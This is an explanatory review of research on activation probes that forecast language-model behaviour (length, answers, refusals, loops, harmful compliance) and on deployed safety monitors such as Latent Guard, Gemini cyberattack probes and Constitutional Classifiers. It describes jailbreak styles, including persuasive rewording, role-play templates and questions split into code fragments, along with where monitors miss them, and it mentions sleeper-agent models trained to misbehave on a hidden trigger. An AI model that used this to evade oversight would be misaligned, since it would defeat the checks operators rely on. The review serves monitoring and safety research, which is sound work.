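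Even then, the experiment would not change the activation at the end of the prompt, because the steering starts only with the response. It is also unclear what the direction represents. In the anachronism task, "impossible" was one of the words it favoured most, so the direction may encode a judgement about the sentence that leads to the answer, rather than the answer itself. The failed steering of GPT-OSS 20B also suggests that an answer direction that a probe can read may have little influence in a reasoning model.

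### Harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies one direction for harm and another for refusal, and both can make a model refuse harmless requests. A refusal therefore doesn't show whether the model now treats the request as harmful or has only become more likely to refuse. To distinguish these cases, the paper adds a question after each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that considers the request harmful should then give the agreeable answer, "Certainly".

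For harmless requests, the normal reply is "No". Steering Qwen2 7B along the harm direction made it answer "Certainly" more often, while steering it along the refusal direction mostly did not change the "No". Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern. This is strong evidence that the two directions are not interchangeable, and it suggests that the refusal direction mainly affects the form of the reply.

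Some of the difference between the two directions' effects could come from where the researchers added them. They added the harm direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all the prompt's tokens, including the template tokens, because the refusal direction had little effect otherwise. A control question unrelated to harm, such as whether the request mentions an animal, would show whether the harm direction simply makes "Certainly" more likely whatever the question.

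### Refusing factual questions

Kazei pushed the activation only once, at the last prompt token, and then let Qwen3-1.7B respond normally. The test used 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly, 30 that it had refused and 30 that it had answered correctly. The columns give the size of the push relative to the activation's average length, and the cells give percentages of responses.

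| Original response | Steered response | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens like a refusal | 3 | 10 | 50 | 97 |
| Wrong answer | Is a refusal | 0 | 0 | 13 | 30 |
| Refusal | Opens like a refusal | 23 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Refusal | Is a refusal | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct answer | Opens like a refusal | 0 | 0 | 10 | 63 |
| Correct answer | Is correct | 100 | 100 | 87 | 57 |

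The strongest steering shown here made 97% of the wrong answers open like refusals, but only 30% became refusals. For example, when asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the unsteered model named Luis Llosa. The steered model began "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez, also incorrectly.

Kazei also forced the model to begin with "As", without changing its activations, and 37% of responses became refusals. Forcing "No" produced 27%. The push could affect the response only through the first token, because it came after the last of Qwen's 28 layers, where no later position can use the changed activation. Greedy decoding then continued as if someone had typed that token. Kazei treats the similar refusal rates as evidence that the push works this way, but the design guarantees it. A stored decision to refuse therefore can't explain the steered refusals.

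On Gemma 2 2B, Kazei pushed activations along the direction at layer 19, where later positions can still use the result. Pushes of 0.3 and 0.9 times the activation's length turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random vectors. In this model, the direction may influence more than the response's opening. But pushing the opposite way left at least 26 of 30 refusals intact, so Gemma probably doesn't depend on this one signal to refuse. On Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei had only 12 wrong answers and used pushes about eight times the activation's length. Pushing either way turned wrong answers into refusals, so the experiment shows little about the direction's effect.

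### The missing experiment

To test whether a model consults a signal, researchers would have to remove or replace the amount naturally present. One method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Copying the whole prompt-end activation would also transfer the topic and everything else it encodes, so a more precise test would swap only the part along the probe's direction:

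h′ = h₁ + ((h₂ − h₁) · u) u

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations for two prompts, and *u* is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. If h₁ = (6, 2), h₂ = (1, 5) and u = (1, 0), the result is (1, 2). It takes the signal's value from the second prompt and keeps the rest of the first prompt's activation.

Suppose two maths problems of equal difficulty usually get responses of 200 and 500 tokens. Researchers could swap the length signals between the two prompts, at the end of each prompt in a middle layer, and sample many responses to each problem. If the first problem's responses grew towards 500 tokens, and equally large changes in random directions had no such effect, the model would be using the signal. If nothing changed, the model might not use the signal, or it might recover the same information from earlier prompt tokens. Repeating the swap across the whole prompt would help distinguish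 these explanations.

None of the five studies performed this swap, and Merzouk and colleagues say their work lacks a test that patches or removes the natural signal. Kazei's reverse push on Qwen comes closest. Before steering, the activation's component along the refusal direction averaged 0.36 of the activation's length for refusals and 0.10 for wrong answers. A push of −0.3 therefore lowered a typical refusal to about 0.06, slightly below a typical wrong answer. After this push, only 12 of 30 refusals remained, while random vectors of the same size left 29 or 30. So the natural signal matters for refusals on Qwen. But this test, too, was at the last layer, where the activation is used to choose the first token, so it shows only that the model uses the signal for that choice.

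In experiments on safety refusals, Arditi and colleagues removed their refusal direction from the whole model, and the model refused less often. This is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction than adding a vector would be, because it takes away something the model would otherwise have had. But removing the direction everywhere doesn't show whether the signal at the end of the prompt matters, or whether the model would form the same refusal without that signal while writing its response.

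## What changes once the model begins to write?

A probe at the end of the prompt makes a single forecast. Once the model starts writing, each token produces new activations that a probe can use to update that forecast. When the model samples, each new token also settles some of the random choices that limit a forecast made from the prompt, so uncertainty about the outcome falls on average.

Suppose a model refuses a prompt in 10% of runs. It opens with a hesitant sentence in 20% of runs, and half of those end in a refusal. None of the other runs do. At the end of the prompt, the best forecast of refusal is 10%, with an expected Brier score of 0.09. After the opening sentence, the best forecast is 50% for the hesitant runs, with an expected score of 0.25, and 0% for the others, with a score of 0. The average score falls to 0.05, although the hesitant runs have become harder to predict.

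The same holds for any outcome *Y*:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | text so far)] + Var(E[Y | text so far])

The left side is the uncertainty at the end of the prompt. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains after the model has written part of the response, and the second measures how much the updated forecasts differ between runs. In the example, 0.09 = 0.05 + 0.04. Because the second term can't be negative, the remaining uncertainty can't exceed the original on average.

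*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) proves that a probe trained at every step to predict the final outcome would ideally output the best possible forecast, which is the expected outcome given all the activations so far. Real probes are less flexible and often use only the latest activation, so their accuracy can fall even as the text makes the outcome clearer.

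### Counting down or estimating again

The simplest way to update a length forecast is to subtract one for every token written. If a probe predicts 200 tokens at the end of the prompt, then after 50 tokens this countdown predicts 150 more. Merzouk and colleagues compared the countdown with their other probe, which estimates the remaining length from the activations at each token. The table shows the average error in tokens over all positions in the responses, with the countdown first and the per-token probe second.

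| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 30 / 34 | 32 / 33 | 138 / 70 |
| Countdown | 5 / 4 | 9 / 5 | 37 / 21 |
| GSM8K | 44 / 37 | 95 / 77 | 83 / 67 |
| MATH | 123 / 110 | 132 / 123 | 132 / 122 |
| MMLU-Pro | 123 / 124 | 127 / 134 | 141 / 139 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 129 / 131 | 192 / 196 | 158 / 134 |
| TriviaQA | 61 / 50 | 141 / 117 | not run |

The per-token probe's error was lower than the countdown's by more than a token in 13 of the 20 cases, within a token of it in two, and higher by 2 to 6 tokens in five. On natural-language datasets, the probe reduced the error by at most 19%. The countdown uses the exact number of tokens written so far, while for the probe, progress has to be estimated from the activations, which may explain the five cases where the probe's error was higher.

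The countdown is also easier to beat because it stays at zero once a response runs past its predicted length. A better rule would predict that some text remains, since the response is still going, and it could do so without new activations. Some of the per-token probe's advantage may therefore come from responses that overran their predicted length, rather than from information about what the model will write next.

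Unlike the countdown, the per-token probe's estimate can rise. Merzouk and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B's solutions to GSM8K problems, where the model sometimes writes "Wait" before reconsidering an answer. The word occurred 55 times in 45 of 1,287 responses. The estimate rose by 72.8 tokens on average at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at comparison tokens, which came from similar positions in responses with similar errors. Of the 7,938 different tokens in the responses, "Wait" had the largest average rise.

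In one response, chosen as an illustration, the probe's estimate of the tokens remaining had fallen to single digits as the model wrote out an answer. It then rose to 71 at the paragraph break and 277 at "Wait", still far below the roughly 800 tokens that remained. All but two of the 55 cases came from the quarter of responses on which the probe was least accurate.

The probe may be responding only to the word "Wait". In its training data, a lot of text usually followed that word, so a predictor given only the text of the response could also learn to raise its estimate there. A better test would check whether the jump is larger before long reconsiderations than before short ones.

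### Why accuracy can dip in the middle

Dong and colleagues reused probes from their earlier experiments at evenly spaced positions in the response to track two of their attributes: the animal in a story and whether a medical exam answer would be correct. Accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough context to make the attribute clear again.

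The model used greedy decoding, so the prompt had already determined the response. The drop therefore can't reflect new uncertainty, and the attribute must have become harder for these probes to read. Activations in the middle of a sentence also have to help predict the next word, and a probe that works well at one position may work poorly at another. Training a separate probe for each position would show how much of the drop comes from this mismatch.

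The recovery in the animal task is simple to explain. The researchers measured up to the token just before the animal's name, where the activation must contain information about the animal because the model is about to write the name. They had deliberately excluded this shortcut at the end of the prompt.

Single activations can also be noisy. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to every token of the prompt and the reasoning in seven reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. When a probe used only the current token, its output changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecasts were much steadier when the probe combined all the tokens so far by keeping the highest value of each of its internal features. The average AUC for predicting a harmful response was 0.93 with this method and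 0.72 with a single token.

How quickly forecasts improve also depends on the attribute. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained another classifier on the shape of the probe's curve over time. It predicted errors in maths almost as well after 5% of the reasoning as after all of it, while predictions of harmful responses improved gradually. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a linear probe predicting whether an answer would be correct reached an AUC above 0.80 after eight tokens of reasoning. A baseline using the text's length and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached 0.59. Eight tokens are too few for much reasoning, so most of this information probably came from the problem itself.

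### Refusals that depend on the reasoning

Some prompts do not determine whether a reasoning model will refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) sampled five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five final responses for each chain of thought. An AI judge scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The table shows the average standard deviation of these scores, first across all responses to a prompt and then across responses that share a chain of thought.

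| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the drop comes from averaging the standard deviation over small groups of responses. Suppose that 24 of the 25 responses to a prompt are refusals and one complies, purely by chance. The standard deviation across all 25 is 0.20. If the responses are split into five groups of five, the group with the compliant response has a standard deviation of 0.40 and the other four have zero, so the average is 0.08. The figure would therefore fall by more than half even if the reasoning had no effect. This could explain three of the four drops, but the drop for GPT-OSS-20B is too large.

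Individual prompts provide better evidence. The distilled Llama model wrote five chains of thought for a request for help with identity theft and stolen credit cards, and ten responses to each chain. All ten responses complied fully for two of the chains, and all ten refused for the other three. A probe at the end of the prompt could at best predict about a 40% chance of compliance.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the reasoning that decided the outcome. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and let the model finish it ten times. For the distilled Llama model, the outcome was often settled after a single sentence. On the identity theft request, the model refused in all 15 runs if it began its reasoning by noting that someone was asking how to do this, but nearly always complied if it began by trying to work out how someone might do it. The same openings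 had similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

The researchers chose 32 prompts per model for this test because different chains of thought led to opposite outcomes on the same prompt, so the results don't show how common such prompts are. Most of the other prompts had much more consistent outcomes.

### Predicting safety partway through the reasoning

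If the reasoning can decide the outcome, a probe should predict that outcome better when it is given more of the reasoning. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested this on open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, whose training on maths and science had weakened their safeguards. They trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each sentence of reasoning to predict whether the final response would be safe. All the prompts were harmful, so a probe that detected only harm could not have told the safe responses from the unsafe ones.

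For a 7-billion-parameter model, the F1 score rose roughly linearly, from about 50 with no reasoning to 75–80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues conclude that reliable prediction requires about half the reasoning. In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the scores levelled off earlier in the reasoning, which is consistent with the early decisions Yamaguchi and colleagues found in these models.

Chan and colleagues compared two ways of training probes to predict a model's final response from partial reasoning. They trained one set on the response that followed many sentences later, and the other on the response the model would give if it stopped reasoning immediately. The second set predicted the final response more accurately, even though it was not trained to do so. They infer that the outcome is often largely settled early and that later reasoning mostly elaborates on it. Another possible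 reason is that an immediate response is a less noisy training label, because fewer random choices come between the activation and the outcome.

### Classifying, detecting and warning

A monitor that runs during generation could classify the finished response, detect a failure under way, or warn before the failure begins. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual scores, such as AUC, measure only how well a monitor classifies, and that only a warning leaves time to prevent the failure.

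They studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches the token limit. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each wrote ten responses to 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. An AI judge marked where each loop began, and people checked the test cases. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it raised an alarm on at most 5% of normal responses in a separate validation set, then recorded when it first raised an alarm in the responses that looped.

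The table compares linear probes with a rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the token limit. Negative numbers mean the alarm came before the loop.

| Model | Monitor | AUC | First alarm before the loop | Median first alarm (tokens from start of loop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Token-limit rule | 0.999 | 0% | +3,276 |
| Apertus 8B | Probe | 0.999 | 66% | −172 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Token-limit rule | 0.999 | 0% | +2,958 |
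| Llama 3.1 8B | Probe | 0.999 | 59% | −137 |
| Mistral 7B | Token-limit rule | 1.000 | 0% | +3,688 |
| Mistral 7B | Probe | 0.992 | 26% | +108 |

The token-limit rule has a nearly perfect AUC because every loop runs to the limit and few other responses do. But it can never warn of a loop, because it raises the alarm only at the last token. AUC doesn't reflect this delay because it is calculated from the highest score in each response, wherever that score occurs. AUC is a poor guide to timing even among probes. On Apertus, two probes with AUCs of 0.998 and 0.999 flagged 4% and 19% of the last 256 tokens before a loop.

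De Negri and colleagues also trained probes together with small additions to the model's layers, which require a second pass through those layers. Across both kinds of probe, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began on Apertus and Llama, but 44 to 108 tokens after it began on Mistral. Randomly placed alarms would have come before the loop 25% of the time on Apertus, 34% on Llama and 17% on Mistral, so Mistral's probes gave only a weak warning signal.

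The successful warnings may depend partly on length. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically start after a normal response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting that a response has run long. The warnings also transferred poorly to programming and medical prompts, which the researchers had left out of training. Llama's standard probe still flagged nearly every loop on these prompts, but only 20% of its first alarms came in time.

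Loops are also rare. Apertus looped in 116 of about 3,650 test responses. Its probe flagged about 76 of these in time, but it also flagged about 200 normal responses. An operator who stopped every flagged response would therefore interrupt more normal responses than looping ones.

Some medical monitors also react to a failure rather than predict it. De Negri and colleagues cite a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, which had an AUC of 0.87 over all its predictions but only 0.62 on those it made before patients met the criteria for sepsis.

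It can also be unclear when a failure begins. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning itself often contained harmful content, so an alarm halfway through the reasoning might come before the harmful response but after the first harmful text. An alarm at the end of the prompt avoids this problem because the model hasn't written anything yet. But it gives all ten responses to a prompt the same score, so it can't show which of them will fail.

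## Can prompt activations serve as an early warning?

An alarm at the end of the prompt can let the operator intervene before the model generates any of the response. The server runs the prefill as usual and copies the activation at the last prompt token. A probe turns this activation into a score, such as a 30% chance that the response will fail. The software compares the score with one or more thresholds to decide whether to let the model answer, stop it, send the prompt to a different model, or pass it to a person or a second classifier for review.

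Each action needs its own threshold because mistakes cost different amounts. Suppose a failed response costs a company $100, a review that always catches the failure costs $2, and blocking a good response costs $20. A review is then worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 2%, and blocking the request is better than allowing an unreviewed response when that chance is above about 17%. These thresholds work only if the probe's scores match the actual failure rates.

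### Skipping the reasoning

Ashok and May used forecasts to save computation. Llama 3.1 8B wrote an explanation before classifying each text, and a linear probe predicted which class it would choose. When the probe was confident, the system returned the predicted class without generating any text. Otherwise, the model wrote its explanation and answered as usual. The 27 datasets covered multiple-choice questions (reduced to two options), sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact-checking.

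This reduced the number of passes through the model by 65% on average, and by 4.7% on the dataset with the smallest reduction. Accuracy fell by at most 1.34 percentage points, and on average it rose by 0.46 points. On 14 of the datasets, the system lost no accuracy and still used 63% fewer passes. Ashok and May counted the prefill as only one pass, so the reduction in computation is probably smaller, particularly for long prompts with short explanations.

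Accuracy could rise because the probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions that the model got wrong. When there are only two options, mispredicting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. The probe was therefore partly solving the task itself, which it could learn to do from up to 50,000 examples per dataset. A classifier that saw only the text might do the same for sentiment or topic, where a few words often determine the label, but Ashok and May report no such baseline. The savings are useful to an operator either way, but they are weak evidence that the model's answer was fixed before its explanation.

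For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Ashok and May also trained the probe and set its threshold on every dataset except the one they tested. The average saving rose to 81%, but average accuracy fell by 2.3 points, which suggests the probe was too often confident on unfamiliar data.

Rerouting can also save money. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used probes to predict which models in a pool would solve a problem, and chose a model accordingly. On MATH, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. The researchers concluded that prediction quality limited the savings more than the routing rule did. That is a problem for reasoning models, because the same probes became less accurate as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer.

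### Forecasting refusals, format errors and low confidence

Ashok and May also trained probes to warn of unwanted behaviour. In the table, coverage is the share of test cases on which the probe was confident enough to make a forecast, and accuracy is measured only on those cases.

| Behaviour | Dataset | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining an unanswerable question | KnownUnknown | over 15% | over 90% |
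| Declining an unanswerable question | SelfAware | 44% | over 90% |
| Refusing a malicious request | WildJailbreak | 83% | over 90% |
| Breaking a required JSON format | Three question sets | over 8% on two, none on the third | at least 84% |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | Three question sets | typically about 4% | described as high |

Errors in a simpler format, a list of exactly three points, were easier to predict than JSON errors. The researchers defined low confidence in two ways. In the first, the model had to state whether it was confident or unsure. The second used perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's words were under the model, and compared the top quarter of answers with the bottom quarter. Leaving out the middle half made the task easier than it would be in practice, where a probe would have to classify those answers too.

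The 90% accuracy combines forecasts of "will refuse" with forecasts of "will answer", so a probe could reach it by confidently forecasting ordinary answers and never warning of a refusal. To judge a warning system, an operator needs to know what share of the failures it catches, which the paper doesn't report. The prompts also told the model when to abstain, so the results may not apply to refusals that a model learned in training.

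Ashok and May list long outputs as a weakness of their probes, but they measured only a small effect, a correlation of about −0.06 between output length and whether the forecast was right. Most of these outputs were probably short explanations, so the result is weak evidence about chains of thought that run to thousands of tokens. More encouragingly, larger models were consistently easier to predict across Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

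### What conformal prediction guarantees

To decide when a probe is confident enough, Ashok and May draw on conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled cases to turn scores into predictions with a guaranteed error rate. Take a probe that forecasts refusals. For each prompt in a calibration set, the method computes:

s = 1 − (the probability that the probe gave to what actually happened)

A high score *s* means a bad forecast. The operator picks an acceptable error rate α, sorts the *n* scores from low to high, and takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new prompt, the prediction includes every outcome whose score is at or below the cut-off.

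Suppose nine calibration prompts have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the cut-off is the eighth-lowest score, 0.60. The prediction therefore includes any outcome that the probe gives a probability of at least 0.40. If the probe gives refusal a probability of 0.85, the prediction is "refusal". If it gives refusal 0.55, an answer has a probability of 0.45, so the prediction is "refusal or answer".

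If the new prompt comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked from lowest to highest. In the first eight places, its score is no higher than the cut-off, so on average at least 80% of such predictions will include the true outcome.

This average covers all new prompts, including those for which the prediction lists both outcomes and so can't be wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions list both outcomes and 20 of the other 40 are wrong. Then 80% of the predictions include the actual outcome, as intended, but only half of those that list a single outcome are right.

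A warning system acts on the definite predictions, and Ashok and May used a different rule for these. They looked for the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on validation data were correct. This rule does not carry the guarantee stated in their paper. One prediction can be enough to satisfy it, because if the most confident prediction is correct, a threshold that includes only that prediction gives 100% accuracy. A probe that guessed at random between two outcomes would pass this way half the time.

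The paper's notation obscures the difference by using α for both the error rate the operator accepts in the guarantee and the accuracy the operator requires in the threshold rule. With the paper's value of 0.9, the guarantee would be for only 10% accuracy. The 90% figure is therefore a target met on validation data. Most of the test results also reached it, but the accuracy of the JSON forecasts fell to 84% on one dataset.

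A simple remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of prompts and check it on another. If the probe makes 29 confident forecasts on the second set and all are correct, the operator can be about 95% sure that its true accuracy is above 90%, because a probe with exactly 90% accuracy would get 29 in a row right only 4.7% of the time.

### When deployment prompts differ

Both the conformal guarantee and this simpler check assume that the prompts in deployment resemble those used for calibration. Suppose a probe's confident forecasts are right 95% of the time on easy prompts and 55% of the time on hard ones. If 90% of its confident forecasts in the calibration set are for easy prompts, they are right 91% of the time overall. If users later send harder prompts, so that only half of its confident forecasts are for easy ones, that figure falls to 75%, even though the probe's scores may look as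 confident as before.

An operator who skips generation never sees what the model would have written, so these errors can go unnoticed. To detect them, the system could generate full responses for a random 1% of confident cases and compare each with its forecast.

Some methods make probes more reliable on unfamiliar data. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that adding a prompt about the monitoring task improved probes considerably, especially when training data was scarce or differed from the test data. The model has to process the added tokens, so this method requires computation beyond the ordinary prefill.

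### Why most alarms can be false

Even a stable, accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests go wrong, and a probe catches 90% of those while raising a false alarm on 5% of the rest:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Goes well | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise this to about 65%. Catching all 100 failures instead of 90 would raise it only to about 17%.

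An operator who blocked every flagged request would turn away more than five good ones for each failure prevented. Sending the flagged requests to a second classifier, an arrangement called a cascade, works much better. If the second classifier confirms 90% of the real failures and 2% of the false alarms, it flags 81 failures and about 10 good requests, so 89% of the final alarms are correct. It runs on fewer than 6% of requests, so it can use more compute per request. However, the cascade cannot catch the ten failures that the probe missed.

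Acting on alarms can also do harm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites evidence that a monitor with an AUC of 0.94 can lower a system's success rate once its alarms trigger interventions. An operator should therefore measure the effects of the interventions as well as how often the alarms are right.

### Detecting harmful requests without a second model

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* introduces Latent Guard, a detector based on the harm signal at the user's last token. It averages the harm score over all layers and flags a request if the average is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to locate the harmful and harmless clusters, and it uses activations that the model computes anyway.

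The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Most of the test prompts were ones that each model had itself misjudged. They included requests disguised by three kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), plain harmful requests that the model had accepted, and harmless requests that it had refused. Each cell shows the percentage of correct classifications, with Latent Guard first and Llama Guard second.

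| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: added string of tokens | 100 / 100 | 91 / 99 | 100 / 98 |
| Jailbreak: persuasive rewording | 42 / 0 | 65 / 7 | 75 / 18 |
| Jailbreak: role-play or other template | 100 / 76 | 100 / 50 | 54 / 91 |
| Harmful but accepted | 94 / 46 | 59 / 37 | 55 / 59 |
| Harmless but refused | 100 / 84 | 79 / 50 | 92 / 50 |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard in 11 of the 15 comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one. Its advantage was largest on persuasive rewording, which Llama Guard almost always missed. But on Qwen2, Latent Guard caught only about half of the template jailbreaks.

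Four of the five rows contain only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on them. The last row measures false alarms, but only on harmless questions with alarming words. Latent Guard wrongly flagged 21% of these on Llama 3. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary requests may be far lower, and given the arithmetic above, an operator would need to know that rate before using Latent Guard to block requests.

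### Monitors that read only the prompt

Developers have begun to use activation probes on commercial models. The probes they describe mostly detect harmful content, and none of them predicts length, final answers or refusals.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the prompt's activations. Their results informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini. Most of their probes combine activations from all the prompt's tokens, not just the last. The table shows the percentage error rates of a linear probe that averages over all tokens, the probe design they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompt.

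| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed: attacks within very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed: attacks built up over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
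| False alarms: legitimate security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because the surrounding text diluted the signal. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores +5, and each token of harmless code scores −1. Adding 900 tokens of code lowers the average from +5 to −0.4, and the probe no longer flags the prompt. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average for each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which additional code can't lower. But a long prompt also contains more harmless passages that could score highly. One design that kept the highest single-token scores caught every long attack but also raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts.

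These probes were trained only on short prompts. Training on long ones also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The design that best caught attacks rewritten as stories missed only 4% of them but raised false alarms on 44% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Real attacks are probably much rarer than the 1% in the earlier example. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the selected probe would raise about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones per million requests, based on its error rates for short attacks and coding requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the uncertain ones. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the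 error bars were wide.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also supports using probes as a first stage. It trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where a mistake could seriously harm the user. On realistic datasets not used in training, the probes' mean AUC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors.

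### Monitors that also read the response

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that monitors both the prompt and the response in every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores each token for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the system smooths the scores so that one unusual token can't trigger an alarm. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller Claude model examines the exchange, and the final decision combines the probe's and the classifier's scores.

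Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which usually means recording a system's decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, close to the alarm rate in the earlier example. The full system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

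Reading the response helps because some requests look harmless until the model starts to answer. An attacker can split a forbidden question into fragments, hide them in the functions of a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that such attacks often became detectable only once the response had begun. They label each exchange as a whole, but their training method gives little weight to tokens that the probe scores as harmless, so the probe can score an innocent opening as harmless even when the exchange later turns harmful.

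According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also runs activation classifiers for sensitive domains on its Sol and Terra models, and these can stop an unsafe answer during generation. OpenAI says that when its real-time misuse classifiers detect a possible violation in a higher-risk case, generation may pause while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. The security company NeuralTrust describes a two-stage system on Claude Opus 5 like the one on Sonnet 4.5.

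All these systems look for harm in a conversation, which a good text classifier can often find too. Forecasting the model's own behaviour would be more useful when the prompt looks innocent. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. It built probes from simple contrasts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. They predicted the misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99 without any information about the trigger. It's unclear whether misbehaviour that arises by accident in training would be as easy to detect.

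### Cost, access and retraining

A probe adds almost no computation if the operator already runs the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In the earlier *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. In a cascade, the second stage accounts for nearly all the added computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its whole system adds about 1% computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

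A company that uses a closed model whose interface returns only text can't get these savings. It has to classify the text with another model or ask the model to predict its own behaviour.

A probe is also specific to one model. Its weights apply to particular entries of that model's activations, and a newly trained model may represent the same information in different entries. After an update, the operator has to collect new activations, retrain the probe and set its threshold again. A harm detector can reuse its old labels, because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on the model. A probe that predicts refusals, length or format errors also needs new labels, because the new model may respond differently to the same prompts.

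Small updates may do less damage. In the Latent Guard paper, a model fine-tuned on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests began to accept other harmful requests too. Its harm scores for those requests hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still have flagged them. The refusal signal also changed little, according to the paper, so a refusal probe might have kept predicting refusals that no longer happened.

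### Failures that the prompt cannot reveal

Some failures depend on facts that the model doesn't have. When Ashok and May tried to predict whether Llama would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, their probes performed close to chance. Probes have been much better at predicting success in maths and programming, perhaps because many hard problems in those fields are recognisably hard.

Other failures depend on chance during generation, so a probe on the prompt can't predict which responses will fail. A second probe during generation may be able to, but its warning would come later.

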